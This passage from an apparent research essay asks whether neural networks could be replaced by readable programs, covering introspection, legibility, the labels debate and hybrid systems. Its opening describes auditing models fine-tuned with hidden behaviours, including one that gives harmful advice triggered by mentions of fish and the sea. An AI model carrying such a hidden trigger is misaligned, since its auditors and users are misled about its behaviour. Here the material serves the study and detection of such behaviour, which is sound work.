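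The method needs the model and the data used to fine-tune it. It compares the model's internal activity on that data with its activity on neutral prompts, and treats the average difference as a representation of the hidden behaviour. It then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to keep this representation active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second part of the training objective keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, since it might otherwise exhibit the behaviour instead, for example by writing in French.

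The researchers counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. The new method's average success rate was 66% across the seven cases and a control model with nothing hidden, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours. The new method also made false claims about distinctive behaviours in fewer answers (29%, compared with 59%), though 29% is still high for an auditor who cannot tell which claims are false.

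The reports were more than a summary of the training data. In the French case, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the model at five stages of fine-tuning. The success rate was at most 8% until the model had learned the behaviour, then rose above 50%, although the data were the same throughout.

However, a report could count as correct without giving the condition that triggered the behaviour. The recipe model's report "I give harmful advice" counted as correct, even though its harmful behaviour depended on mentions of fish and the sea. A program without that condition would wrongly predict harmful advice every time.

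### Training for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour part of the training objective. Training would maximise

*L* + λ × (average of φ)

where *L* is the usual objective, φ is 0 when the description and the behaviour agree and −1 when they do not, and λ sets how much agreement matters. The first term is needed because agreement alone is too easy. A model that always answers "A" and says so would be perfectly consistent.

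Training could make a model's description of itself fit its behaviour, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, or make its behaviour fit the description. Pres and colleagues expect each kind of training to help the other. The second kind would suit the introspective route if the description were a program, because a computer could calculate φ by running the program and comparing its output with the model's. But the model might then lose abilities that its program could not express.

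### Descriptions that can be run

None of these experiments had a model write a program that predicts the model's own outputs. Most of the descriptions were single predictions or English phrases, which a computer cannot run directly. A computer can run the importances from Plunkett and colleagues once someone puts them into the scoring rule.

A language model can run another kind of description when it is given as a prompt. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B new words by training only the numbers that represent each word. One word made the model answer in a single sentence, and another made it answer incorrectly. They then asked Gemma what the words meant and used its definitions in prompts in place of the words. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and Gemma's longer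 definitions produced 83%.

A description can pass this test even though people may not understand it. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, although no English speaker would expect it to. A language model also has to interpret the description, so most of the computation remains in its weights.

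### A test for a program about oneself

A proper test of the introspective route would start with a fixed model, *f*, and a limited kind of task. The model would see some examples of its own behaviour and write a program, *p*, that predicts its other answers. An outsider would write a program from the same examples. Neither program could call a language model, and the authors would not see the test inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The score is the share of test inputs on which the program and the model agree:

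agreement = (number of inputs *xᵢ* for which *p*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)) / *n*

The Stanford student project on code explanations already rewards programs for agreement on held-out cases. Adding a comparison with an outsider would make this a test of introspection.

Suppose models A and B each decide whether to approve loan applications. Each model sees 200 of its own decisions and 200 of the other's, then writes one program describing itself and another describing the other model. A third model, nearly identical to A, also writes a program describing A. The table shows for how many of 1,000 new applications each program's output matches the decision of the model it describes. All the numbers are invented.

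| Author of the program | Matches with A's decisions | Matches with B's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 790 |
| B | 820 | 840 |
| Near twin of A | 875 | – |
| No author: always give the commonest decision | 700 | 650 |

A's program about A gets 60 more matches than B's program about A. Suppose that only A's program is right on 80 applications, and only B's is right on 20. If the programs were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about 50 of those 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. A can't just be the better programmer either, because B wrote the better program about B.

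The twin's program is only five matches behind, which could easily be luck. The twin may have described itself and been right about A because the two usually make the same decisions. To test this, we could collect 200 more applications on which A and its twin disagree. If A's program matched A's decisions on 130 of these and the twin's program matched them on only 90, A's program would contain information specific to A.

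The stricter definition from Song, Lederman and colleagues would require another comparison. While writing its program, A might simulate its own decisions on many imaginary applications, which would give it more examples than the outsider has. A second outsider should therefore be able to question A, using no more computation in total than A used. If this outsider's program did as well as A's, others could gain any advantage A had without using more computation.

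A clear win for A would show only that its program predicts its behaviour better. To test whether the program is faithful, researchers would have to change the mechanism it describes. Suppose one line rejects applicants who have missed a payment. The researchers could suppress the internal feature that represents missed payments in A, delete that line from the program and compare A's decisions with the program's on new applications. If the decisions still agreed, that would be evidence that the line described part of how A makes its decisions.

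## What makes a program readable

Premise 3 is that people can read the resulting program. A program may predict a model's decisions perfectly, and even follow the same steps, but still be useless to someone who can't understand it. Supporters of code often take readability for granted because programmers read code every day. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) criticised a similar habit in machine learning, where many researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He doubted the common claim that simple statistical models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and divided transparency into parts that also apply to programs.

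### The parts of legibility

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This depends more on size than on format. Lipton points out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact network. Anyone can work through `step`, the program for the room with the key, in their head. They could also work through the network of 311 numbers on paper, with 288 multiplications per prediction. They would get the right answer but learn little about the room.

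He also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in every case can have more than a million endings, but following one case to its ending takes only a minute. Someone who does this can explain that decision but can't say what the tree will do in general. The same is true of a programmer who watches a large program run once, line by line.

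Another part of legibility is what Lipton calls decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The unsimplified MIPS program for summing the last five numbers was easy to run by hand but not decomposable, because its variables were mixtures of those numbers. Even when a part seems to have a clear meaning, that meaning may depend on the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

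The explanation of each part also has to be true. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor can understand the rule "asthma lowers the risk", but the model's "risk" is the risk under the usual treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment might withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

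A similar mistake could occur in the room. Suppose the agent has a camera, and a separate piece of code sets `has_key` to true whenever square 1 is empty. While the agent is alone, this is always correct, and replay verification finds no errors. If a visitor then walks in and takes the key, the program wrongly predicts that the agent can open the door. The variable only ever meant that the key was gone from square 1, and someone who read only `step` could not have discovered this.

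### The argument from labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, bases a general objection on this problem. His example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect. In the diagram, the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

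1. The labels have no effect on the computation. The same diagram could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and the temperature of their bedroom, how those affect their sleep, and how sleep affects their work the next day.
2. Interpreting a system means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world. For a network, a success would be finding a unit that reliably responds to trees.
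3. To compare the two fairly, we should therefore remove the labels from the diagram and try to work out what each part represents. This is the same problem that we face with a network, and we are no better at solving it.

Wentworth concludes that the diagram only looks more interpretable. He suggests we may be lucky that networks are ahead, because a variable called "sprinkler" makes people think they understand it when they don't, while nobody thinks they understand an unlabelled unit.

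In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he has to prove. He should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that recorded happiness as a state of mind by linking the symbols `HAPPINESS` and `STATE-OF-MIND`. If we rename the second symbol `G1073`, the program seems to contain much less knowledge. Yudkowsky would replace every name, and observes that the program doesn't regenerate the English names once they are removed.

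Language models make McDermott's warning more pressing, because they were trained on so much well-named code that they can produce sensible names whether or not the code is right. But the argument leaves out that names can also influence which program a language model writes, as with the field called `locked`, even though they have no effect when the program runs.

### The room without its names

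McDermott's test is easy to apply to `step`. Here is the same function with meaningless names and with numbers in place of the four actions:

```python
def f(a, b, c, d):
    if d == 0 and a > 0:
        a = a - 1
    elif d == 1 and a < 4:
        a = a + 1
    elif d == 2 and a == 1:
        b = True
    elif d == 3 and a == 4 and b:
        c = True
    return a, b, c
```

A programmer can still find out a lot from this. If `a` starts between 0 and 4, it stays in that range and changes by at most one at a time. Once `b` or `c` becomes true, it stays true. If both start false, `c` can never be true without `b`, which rules out 5 of the 20 states. The programmer can also work out that the fastest way to make `c` true when `a` starts at 0 is to choose actions 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3.

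But nothing in the code shows that `a` is a position or that `b` has anything to do with a key. The function could equally well describe a chemical experiment in which `a` is the temperature of a liquid, `b` is whether the liquid contains a catalyst that dissolves only at temperature 1, and `c` is whether a spark at temperature 4 has set off a reaction. So Wentworth is right that the code alone does not connect its symbols to the world.

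However, the names are much easier to restore here than in McDermott's example, because each variable in `f` has a distinct role, whereas his `HAPPINESS` symbol had nothing inside it. Someone watching the agent and the variables together would soon see that `a` is the agent's square. They could watch the network's sixteen hidden units in the same way, but there may be no short name for a unit that responds to several conditions at once. A name can be restored only if the part has one clear meaning, a condition the argument from labels overlooks.

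### Replies to Wentworth

In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought Wentworth had overstated it. Suppose a network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for a task and a probabilistic program needs only 5. The program is clearly easier to interpret, since a person has far fewer meanings to work out. If the network needs a quadrillion parameters and the program needs a trillion, the program is still smaller, but nobody can understand either.

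Another commenter doubted that programs would usually be so much smaller. The commenter thought that a model can work with far fewer parameters only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain it, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that there is little more to learn from them. The room with the key meets the first condition. So do most of the games in which learned programs have done well, because people designed those games with a small set of rules.

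A commenter who works on probabilistic programming distinguished interpretable names from interpretable structure. Researchers often let a learner build programs only from parts that people have defined. A language for describing measurements over time might have parts for a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. If the learned program contains the part for a cycle, the measurements probably repeat, whatever the learner called its variables, because the part's definition fixes what it does. Similarly, `f` remained partly readable because `and`, `==` and `>` kept their meanings. Predefined parts help less with DreamCoder, which adds its own functions to the language, because readers have to work out what those functions do.

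Byrnes accepted that such programs are easier to interpret than neural networks, but doubted that this advantage would be enough as the programs grew. A program about the whole world would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, rules about what to wear and which method to try on a mathematical problem. He thought it might be a billion times more complicated than a program that models handwritten characters, and he could not see how anyone would name in English all the intuitions a great mathematician uses. The probabilistic programmer replied that people already build large models, such as the Unity game engine and epidemic simulators, that no individual fully understands but that are far more interpretable than neural networks.

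These examples show that size alone does not make a program unreadable, but the people who wrote them had to understand one another's work, so they divided it into parts with agreed purposes. A learner is under no such pressure unless its score rewards legibility, as Juliano proposed. Wentworth thinks his argument also applies to large programs written by people, where many ordinary bugs arise because variables stop matching what they are supposed to represent. He grants that the problem is much worse in a learned system of the same size.

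Part of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". One commenter, Alex Khripin, imagined a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. He considered it interpretable because a reader can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth considered it uninterpretable as a tree detector because its "tree" variable does not reliably track trees. Khripin is right if the aim is to predict the program's failures, which is what the definition of legibility in premise 3 requires. But someone who trusted the variable's name without reading the code that computes its value would be misled, as Wentworth fears.

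Leonhart (2026), in *A New Approach to Interpretability*, tries to avoid the problem with a check that does not depend on names. Programs in her language, Sutra, compile into networks. After a network has been trained further, Sutra can write the trained parameters back into source code that compiles into a network with the same behaviour, to within rounding error. So far, this works only for particular parameters in a proof of concept. The check would show whether the code matches the network, which belongs to premise 2. But the stripped function `f` would pass the same kind of check against `step`, so passing it does not make a program readable.

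### Experiments with readers

*Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017) provides direct evidence that descriptive names help people. In its experiment, 72 professional C# developers looked for defects in short pieces of code whose variables were named with single letters, abbreviations or whole words. Every developer saw all three styles. They found defects 19% faster on average with whole words, while letters and abbreviations did not differ significantly. The effect is useful but modest. The code was short enough for developers to work out what a variable did without a descriptive name, so names may matter more in a long program, where readers cannot check every function.

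Language models can depend too much on names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the names of two built-in Python functions. For example, after the line `len, print = print, len`, the name `len` prints a value and `print` returns a length. Models asked to complete code after such a line tended to use the names in the ordinary way, which was now wrong. Some larger models were more confident in the wrong answer than the smaller ones. Newer models may well do better, but anyone who relies on a language model to read learned programs should test it with misleading names.

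A few researchers have studied how well people understand programs that a machine has learned. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examined logic programs, which define relations such as "grandparent" by rules. People's understanding depended on how complex a program was and on whether it contained invented relations without meaningful names. In another experiment, participants could not learn a relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the definition that a learning system had found. This is good evidence for premise 3 on a small scale, because the program gave people knowledge that they had failed to get from the same kind of data.

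A learned program can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who learned without help, those given rules within certain limits on complexity did significantly better, while those given rules beyond the limits did significantly worse. Both sets of rules were explicit and symbolic, so having that form was not enough to make them useful.

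Understanding how a model works doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some people could see how it calculated its predictions. Those who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

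These participants were not programmers, and expert readers have done better. Lee and colleagues found the counting error in their Transformer Program by reading its code, after a sampled test had missed it. But they were specialists studying a small program they had trained themselves. None of these experiments gave independent readers a long program that a language model had written about an unfamiliar environment, the case that matters most for the proposal.

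A label can also sound right but contain too little information. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, tests this on one component of a language model. The researchers trained a replacement for the component that has only a few units active at a time, and used a language model to write an English explanation of each unit. Another language model then predicted each unit's activity from its explanation and the surrounding text. When the researchers substituted these predictions for the real activity, the original model did about as badly as when they replaced the component's output with zeros. The explanations might have given a person a rough idea of the units, but they were not detailed enough to replace them.

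### Measuring legibility

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions of interpretability do not tell researchers how to test for it. They propose four conditions that a model could pass or fail. One of them, inference equivariance, requires roughly that translating and predicting give the same result in either order. If *t* translates the program's variables into terms the reader uses, then for an input *x*

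*t*(program(*x*)) = reader(*t*(*x*))

In the room, given the state (3, True, False) and the action "right", the program might return (4, True, False), which translates as "at the door with the key, door closed". A reader told that the agent has the key and is one step from the closed door should predict the same result. If they predict something else, either they misunderstood the rule or the translation is wrong.

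Researchers could test a learned program in several such ways, and each can be tried on the room.

| Measure | Test in the room |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Readers see the code and a new situation, and say what will happen next. A comparison group sees only recorded moves. |
| Dependence on names | New readers take the same test with `f` instead of `step`, and a key to the inputs and outputs. |
| Accuracy of labels | Researchers change one thing in the room, for instance by letting a visitor take the key, and check whether the right variable changes. |
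| Finding errors | Researchers delete `and has_key` from some copies of the code, and count how often readers notice and how often they report errors in correct copies. |
| Making changes | Readers must move the key to square 2. Exactly four of the 80 cases should then have a different result. |

The prediction test needs a comparison group because readers may do well just by knowing how keys and doors usually work. The code helps only if people who have it predict better than people who have the recorded moves. The test should also include situations that break the usual expectations, such as a door that opens without a key, because readers who guess from the names will get these wrong.

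Reading a program could add the most to ordinary testing by helping people find errors. Deleting `and has_key` changes the result in only one of the 80 cases, the one in which the agent tries the closed door without the key. A test of ten cases chosen at random would miss the error seven times out of eight. A person who knows that the door should need a key could notice the missing condition at once, although the experiments with flat prices are a reason to measure this rather than assume it.

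Researchers should report the size of the program, the readers' experience and the time they had, because the results would mean little without them. For a large program, they should also ask about behaviour that depends on several widely separated parts of the code, since people may understand every function they are shown but still fail to predict what the functions do together. Repeating the tests on programs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines would show how quickly readers' predictions get worse as programs grow, which is what Byrnes and the probabilistic programmer disagreed about.

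## Whether programs can do what networks do

Premise 4 is that the program performs nearly as well as a network. A program that everyone can read is of limited use if a network does the same job much better. So far the premise has held mainly in small worlds with exact rules, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a capable model can often master such worlds without keeping a program. Nobody has written a readable program that describes photographs or holds a conversation as well as a trained network. Researchers disagree about whether such programs are hard to find or do not exist.

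### Learning a task and carrying it out

Tegmark and Omohundro attribute networks' success to how they learn. A network is differentiable, which means a slight change to a weight changes the error slightly, at a rate the training algorithm can calculate. Suppose a network with a single weight *w* predicts *wx*, and the right answer for *x* = 1 is 1. The squared error is (1 − *w*)². At *w* = 0.6 the error is 0.16 and its slope is −0.8, so the algorithm raises *w*. At *w* = 0.7 the error is 0.09.

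In the program for the room with the key, small corrections don't gradually reduce the error. If a learner has put the key on square 4 by mistake, moving it to square 3 or 2 leaves just as many predictions wrong. Only moving it to square 1 reduces the number, and the results from the other squares don't show the learner that it should try square 1.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". They argue that a trained network carries out a fixed computation, and that other software can use the same parallel hardware just as efficiently. They therefore expect no loss of performance when equivalent verified code replaces a network. They think the code may even be more efficient, because older methods have beaten networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known points when there are few variables. In the room, the network needs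 288 multiplications for each prediction, while `step` needs at most six tests.

In one sense the argument has to be right, because anyone can write a network's formula in a few lines of Python that load the weights from a file. This program gives the same answers as the network, but it is no easier to read. The argument holds for readable programs only if successful training means there is "a good algorithm" that someone could write down separately from the weights. Training guarantees only that the weights work, and there may be no description of what they do that is much shorter than the weights.

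### Tasks that may have no short description

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that this is the usual case. He was the reader who objected, in a comment on Skalse's post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, that intelligence may be too messy to interpret. He argued that every known example of intelligent behaviour comes from a large mass of optimised computation, either a brain or a deep network, and none from an expert system. Perhaps we can describe brains and deep networks only at a high level, for instance as the results of approximate statistical inference from an enormous amount of data. Such a description might be true without helping anyone predict what the system will do next.

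The track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labour of writing expert systems by hand may explain the lack of intelligent ones. But recent attempts by language models also support Millidge's objection. For example, the networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits did far worse than a trained network.

Another commenter gave a possible example of the mess from chess, where a strong player may have to favour some odd-looking feature of a position just because positions with that feature have tended to win. The commenter doubted that anyone would ever fully explain the best chess networks, since the answer to "why?" would so often be "on average this works well".

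Skalse does not think this makes a program unreadable. People often give each other advice like this, such as starting a maze from the end, and we can understand it without knowing why it works. Any chain of "why" questions eventually reaches one we can't answer. He would therefore accept a program made of many simple heuristics, as long as each one is intelligible.

This is convincing for one heuristic but less so for a million. Suppose a chess program gives each position the score

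score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ*

where each *f* is 1 if the position has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and each *w* says how much that feature matters. With ten features, a reader can guess which of two positions the program will prefer. With a million, someone who spent a minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all, and would still have to add up thousands of numbers to find out which position wins. Legibility, as premise 3 defines it, includes predicting what the whole will do. A program like this would have a name for every part, but its behaviour would depend on a long list of numbers, much as a network's does.

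### What follows from Skalse's conditional

Skalse replied to Millidge that if full interpretability is possible, then readable programs exist for every important task that networks can do. Skalse reasoned that someone with an explanation complete enough to work out a network's answer to any input could write that explanation down as instructions for a computer to follow. The resulting program would do what the network does, and people could understand it because they understood the explanation.

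The chess commenter turned this into a comparison between two problems:

1. Given a network, explain how it works.
2. Given a network, produce any program that does the task about as well, and explain how that program works.

A solution to problem 1 also solves problem 2, since the network can serve as the program. Problem 2 is therefore no harder than problem 1, and it may be much easier because the program's writer can choose a different method. In chess, for example, the writer can write the search through possible moves in plain code, without having to explain how a network might do something similar.

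Researchers who hope to explain networks completely can't also hold that readable programs for the same tasks are impossible. But complete explanations may not be possible, and if they aren't, we can't conclude from this whether such programs are.

Skalse accepts that a readable program may exist but be infeasible to find, even with the help of powerful AI. Similarly, if I multiply two 300-digit prime numbers and give you only the product, you know the two factors exist, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. People can do many things that they cannot write programs for, and Skalse regards it as an open question how far the same will be true of language models.

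The conditional also places no limit on the program's size. Skalse wonders whether it makes sense to say that no interpretable program can do a task. Without a limit on length, it makes little sense, because a table listing the right answer to every possible input would do any finite task, and each line of the table would be clear. The claim becomes meaningful once we specify how long the program may be and how much time its readers have. Millidge's objection is best understood as a claim about those limits, and Skalse's conditional does not refute it.

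### Chess engines, human concepts and flowers

Segerie and Gédéon offer evidence that useful programs need not be enormous. Stockfish, their example of a chess engine that improved without getting longer, gained 780 rating points over its first ten versions. Under the Elo system, a player with an advantage of *d* points should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For *d* = 780 this is 0.989, so the tenth version should take about 99 points from 100 games against the first. Both versions were far too strong for most people.

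A chess engine can get much of its strength from short code that examines huge numbers of positions. This works because the rules determine exactly what each move leads to. There is no such exact rule for judging how good a position is, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers began using a neural network for this.

Segerie and Gédéon also describe a case in which code caught up with learning from human judgments. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but the result was less elegant than the backflip of a robot trained on about 900 human judgments. Later, a system called Eureka used a language model to write reward functions that worked better than those of human experts and stayed short as they improved. However, a reward function only scores the movement. A network still has to learn how to perform the movement, and Segerie and Gédéon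 would need code for that too.

By one estimate, a program that holds everything a person knows would have about 100 million lines of code, the reported size of Apple's operating system macOS. This assumes that a person learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, which gives about 10 million concepts, and that each takes ten lines of code. That number of concepts seems generous, since it allows no time for sleep.

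The estimate of ten lines per concept is much more doubtful. A child can learn what a zebra is in a minute because she can already see stripes, legs and animals. Ten lines might be enough to say that a zebra is a striped animal like a horse, but only if other code can find stripes and horses in a picture. The estimate leaves out abilities such as vision, which a person already has when learning a new concept.

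One flower classifier gives some idea of how many weights a visual concept needs. Its detectors for petals, disks, leaves and stems have 960 weights each, and the two small networks that combine their answers have 25 each. That makes 3,890 in all, while the plain network used for comparison has fewer than 1,000. The system with separate detectors made three times as many mistakes (24%, compared with 8%), despite having about four times as many weights.

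Accuracy fell at each stage, from about 90% for petals and disks to 85% for whole flower heads and 76% for complete pictures. Part of the loss may have come from training the part detectors only on pieces cut out and placed on a black background. A better prototype might do much better, but in this one, just dividing the task into named parts reduced accuracy.

### How much code models can write

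If a program with human-level knowledge did need 100 million lines, a recent project suggests that writing them would no longer be the main obstacle. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating it into Rust, a language that automatically catches many memory errors. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who did much of the work with a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. About 50 automated workflows completed the translation in 11 days, at times with 64 copies of the model writing code in parallel. Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a year.

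The Rust version has about 780,000 lines and cost $165,000, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz (*JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*). Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that this apparently excludes the cost of the servers that ran the tests. On 27 July, Lockwood found that the new version was still unreleased and that open change requests from the team's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Bun (2026) announced the release on 20 August.

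At the reported price, 100 million lines of code would cost about $21 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Writing them at the reported speed would take almost four years, or less with more copies of the model.

However, Claude was working from Zig code that already specified line by line what Bun should do, and Sumner wanted a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The test suite, with a million checks, was written in a third language, so it could test the new version just as it had tested the old one. A model asked to write a program that recognises faces has no existing program to translate. It could test its program on a large set of labelled photographs, but a failure would seldom show which rule was missing.

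### Programs with networks inside them

Some parts of a task seem to suit code and others do not, so many researchers combine code with neural networks. The code usually holds the rules and the network handles perception. If the room with the key had a camera, a network could take the image and output the agent's square, whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. `step` would then use this information to predict what each action does.

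The whole system can perform badly even if its rules are perfect. The quickest way to open the door from square 0 takes six actions. If the network describes the picture correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of six correct descriptions in a row is 0.99⁶, or 94%. Over 100 actions, it falls to 37%. Checking every line of `step` would not reveal these mistakes, because they come from the network's weights.

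*Code World Model*, published in August 2026 and unrelated to Meta's network of that name, uses a network to produce pictures rather than interpret them. It pairs a coding agent with a video model to simulate game-like worlds. If a player kills the ruler of a city and leaves, the city's succession, trade and alliances should all change while nobody is watching. A video model is unlikely to keep track of these changes, since it usually trains on clips of less than a minute. Instead, the coding agent decides on the consequences and writes them into a program. The program updates positions, collisions and other details many times a second without calling the agent.

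With *E* for the state held in code, *A* for an action and *V* for the visual state, the two parts work as follows:

*E*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*E*ₜ, *A*ₜ),  *V*ₜ₊₁ ~ *G*(*V*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

Here *T* is the agent and its code together, *G* is the video model, and ~ means that the video model samples its result at random, with likelier results drawn more often. The video model receives a text description and a rough animation, but not the code. Simple shapes in the animation show where everything is and how the camera moves, and the video model fills in appearance and fine movement.

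The researchers adapted an existing video model using about 5.6 hours of recorded play from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the coding agent. In their examples, the video follows the rough animation closely, but they report no measurements. They generated the video after recording the animation, so nobody could yet play in the finished world. They gave the agent existing code for player controls, collisions and the main loop, because agents still struggle to write complex game mechanisms from scratch.

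A reader of the program could find out that the ruler is dead and which rules now apply in the city. The code also shows which consequences the coding agent chose, but its reasons for choosing them are hidden in its weights. The reader also couldn't learn from the program how the world handles local motion and physical contact, which the researchers leave to the video model. In the equations, *V* has no effect on the next *E*, so if the video shows a bridge cracking while the code treats it as sound, characters can still cross it unless the agent adds the damage to the program.

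Mixed systems can have very different proportions of code and network. The chess commenter noted that a program with a plain-code search becomes even more interpretable if it judges positions with a sum of scores for named features instead of a network. Researchers would have to measure how much of the network's work can move to code without weakening play.

### A world model written by compression

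*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a finished product that contains no network. The aim is a world model in symbolic code, detailed enough to help solve hard scientific problems, which people could study like a large codebase or a physics textbook. Ruthenis agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro that searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn, so the learning process could take any form as long as its output is symbolic.

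The proposal assumes that the world has natural abstractions, high-level facts that any efficient learner would pick out. Imagine 100 thermometers in one room. Their readings rise and fall together, but once we know the room's temperature, *T*, the small remaining errors are independent:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀₀ | *T*) = P(*x*₁ | *T*) × … × P(*x*₁₀₀ | *T*)

The temperature is the information that all the readings share. If each reading takes 10 bits, listing all 100 separately takes 1,000 bits. Storing the temperature once in 10 bits and each reading's error in 3 bits takes only 310. The shortest description of the data therefore contains the abstraction. Ruthenis expects the same to happen at every level, so that a good enough compression program, given varied data about the world, would produce an organised hierarchy in which each fact appears once.

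To make the hierarchy readable, Ruthenis would measure the program's length in a language people know, such as Python. The program might still invent a better language for describing the world, but it would have to define that language in Python first. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that people could follow. Hiding a neural network in the program would make it much longer, because every weight would count toward the length.

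The space a network's weights take up may not be enough to rule networks out. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes. Ruthenis's example dataset, the Pile, is about 800 gigabytes of text, and a network that predicted this text well could save far more than two gigabytes. A readable hierarchy would beat the network only if it compressed the data even better. Ruthenis says it must, provided the world has the right structure, but Millidge would dispute that assumption.

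Ruthenis cites how people understand the world as evidence for that structure. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet we understand economies and living bodies by dividing them into parts and those parts into smaller ones. But we also know things that we can't divide like this, such as how to recognise a friend's face. Ruthenis concedes that we may understand parts of our own world models only by intuition, and would accept a program that we understood as well as we understand those models.

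An earlier essay by Ruthenis, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, concedes part of Millidge's case. It argues that a mind's knowledge of the world should have a consistent format because many parts of the mind use it. The mind's heuristics for acting need no common format, so their insides may be "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc", and people might have to interpret them one at a time. The essay also reports evidence against a single well-organised store of knowledge in the language models of its time. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it talked about the tower as if it were there but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that more capable systems will keep their knowledge in better order.

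The plan has not yet produced a working system, and one of its three main problems is circular. The program needs many examples of the same thing to learn an abstraction, but it already needs the abstraction to recognise them as examples of the same thing. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to solve this.

A commenter who works on program induction, the learning of programs from data, thought the plan would require nearly solving that field's central problem. Researchers in the field have long used neural networks to guide their searches and built programs in hierarchies, as DreamCoder does, so the commenter could not see what new advantage Ruthenis had. Ruthenis replied that the tools would come from other fields and offered to give the reasons privately.

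Another commenter objected that there is no end to what a program could learn. It could discover more about the wrinkles in shirts than anyone has ever known, and only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one subject instead of another. Ruthenis would have people choose the subject by giving the program data about it. This seems workable for cell biology, for example, but it would give up some of the generality that makes networks useful.

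### The price of pressure towards readable code

Instead of hoping that compression will produce readable code, developers could reward readability directly. Training would then minimise

error + λ × *C*

where *C* measures how hard the result is to read and λ sets how much this matters. If λ is small, the learner gains more by reducing its errors and ends up nearly as messy as before. If λ is large, it has to reject most of the solutions that would have worked. Sparse transformers show how high the price can be, since they need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. Better engineering might reduce that, but those networks still consist of weights, and requiring actual code would restrict the learner further.

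Developers also have to find a good measure for *C*. Length is easy to count, but the shortest program is often hard to read. In code golf, a game where programmers solve a problem in as few characters as possible, the winning entries tend to be baffling. Ruthenis expects some of this unreadability in a compressed world model and hopes that practical adjustments will limit it.

A program can have a readable structure without performing worse if that structure matches the problem. The chess commenter believed that requiring a program to search through possible moves in plain code does not weaken its play, and Stockfish's developers kept their search when they added a network. They could impose this structure because people already knew that looking ahead was the right way to play chess. Nobody knows what the corresponding structure would be for recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter.

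## Checking a program whose writer is not trusted

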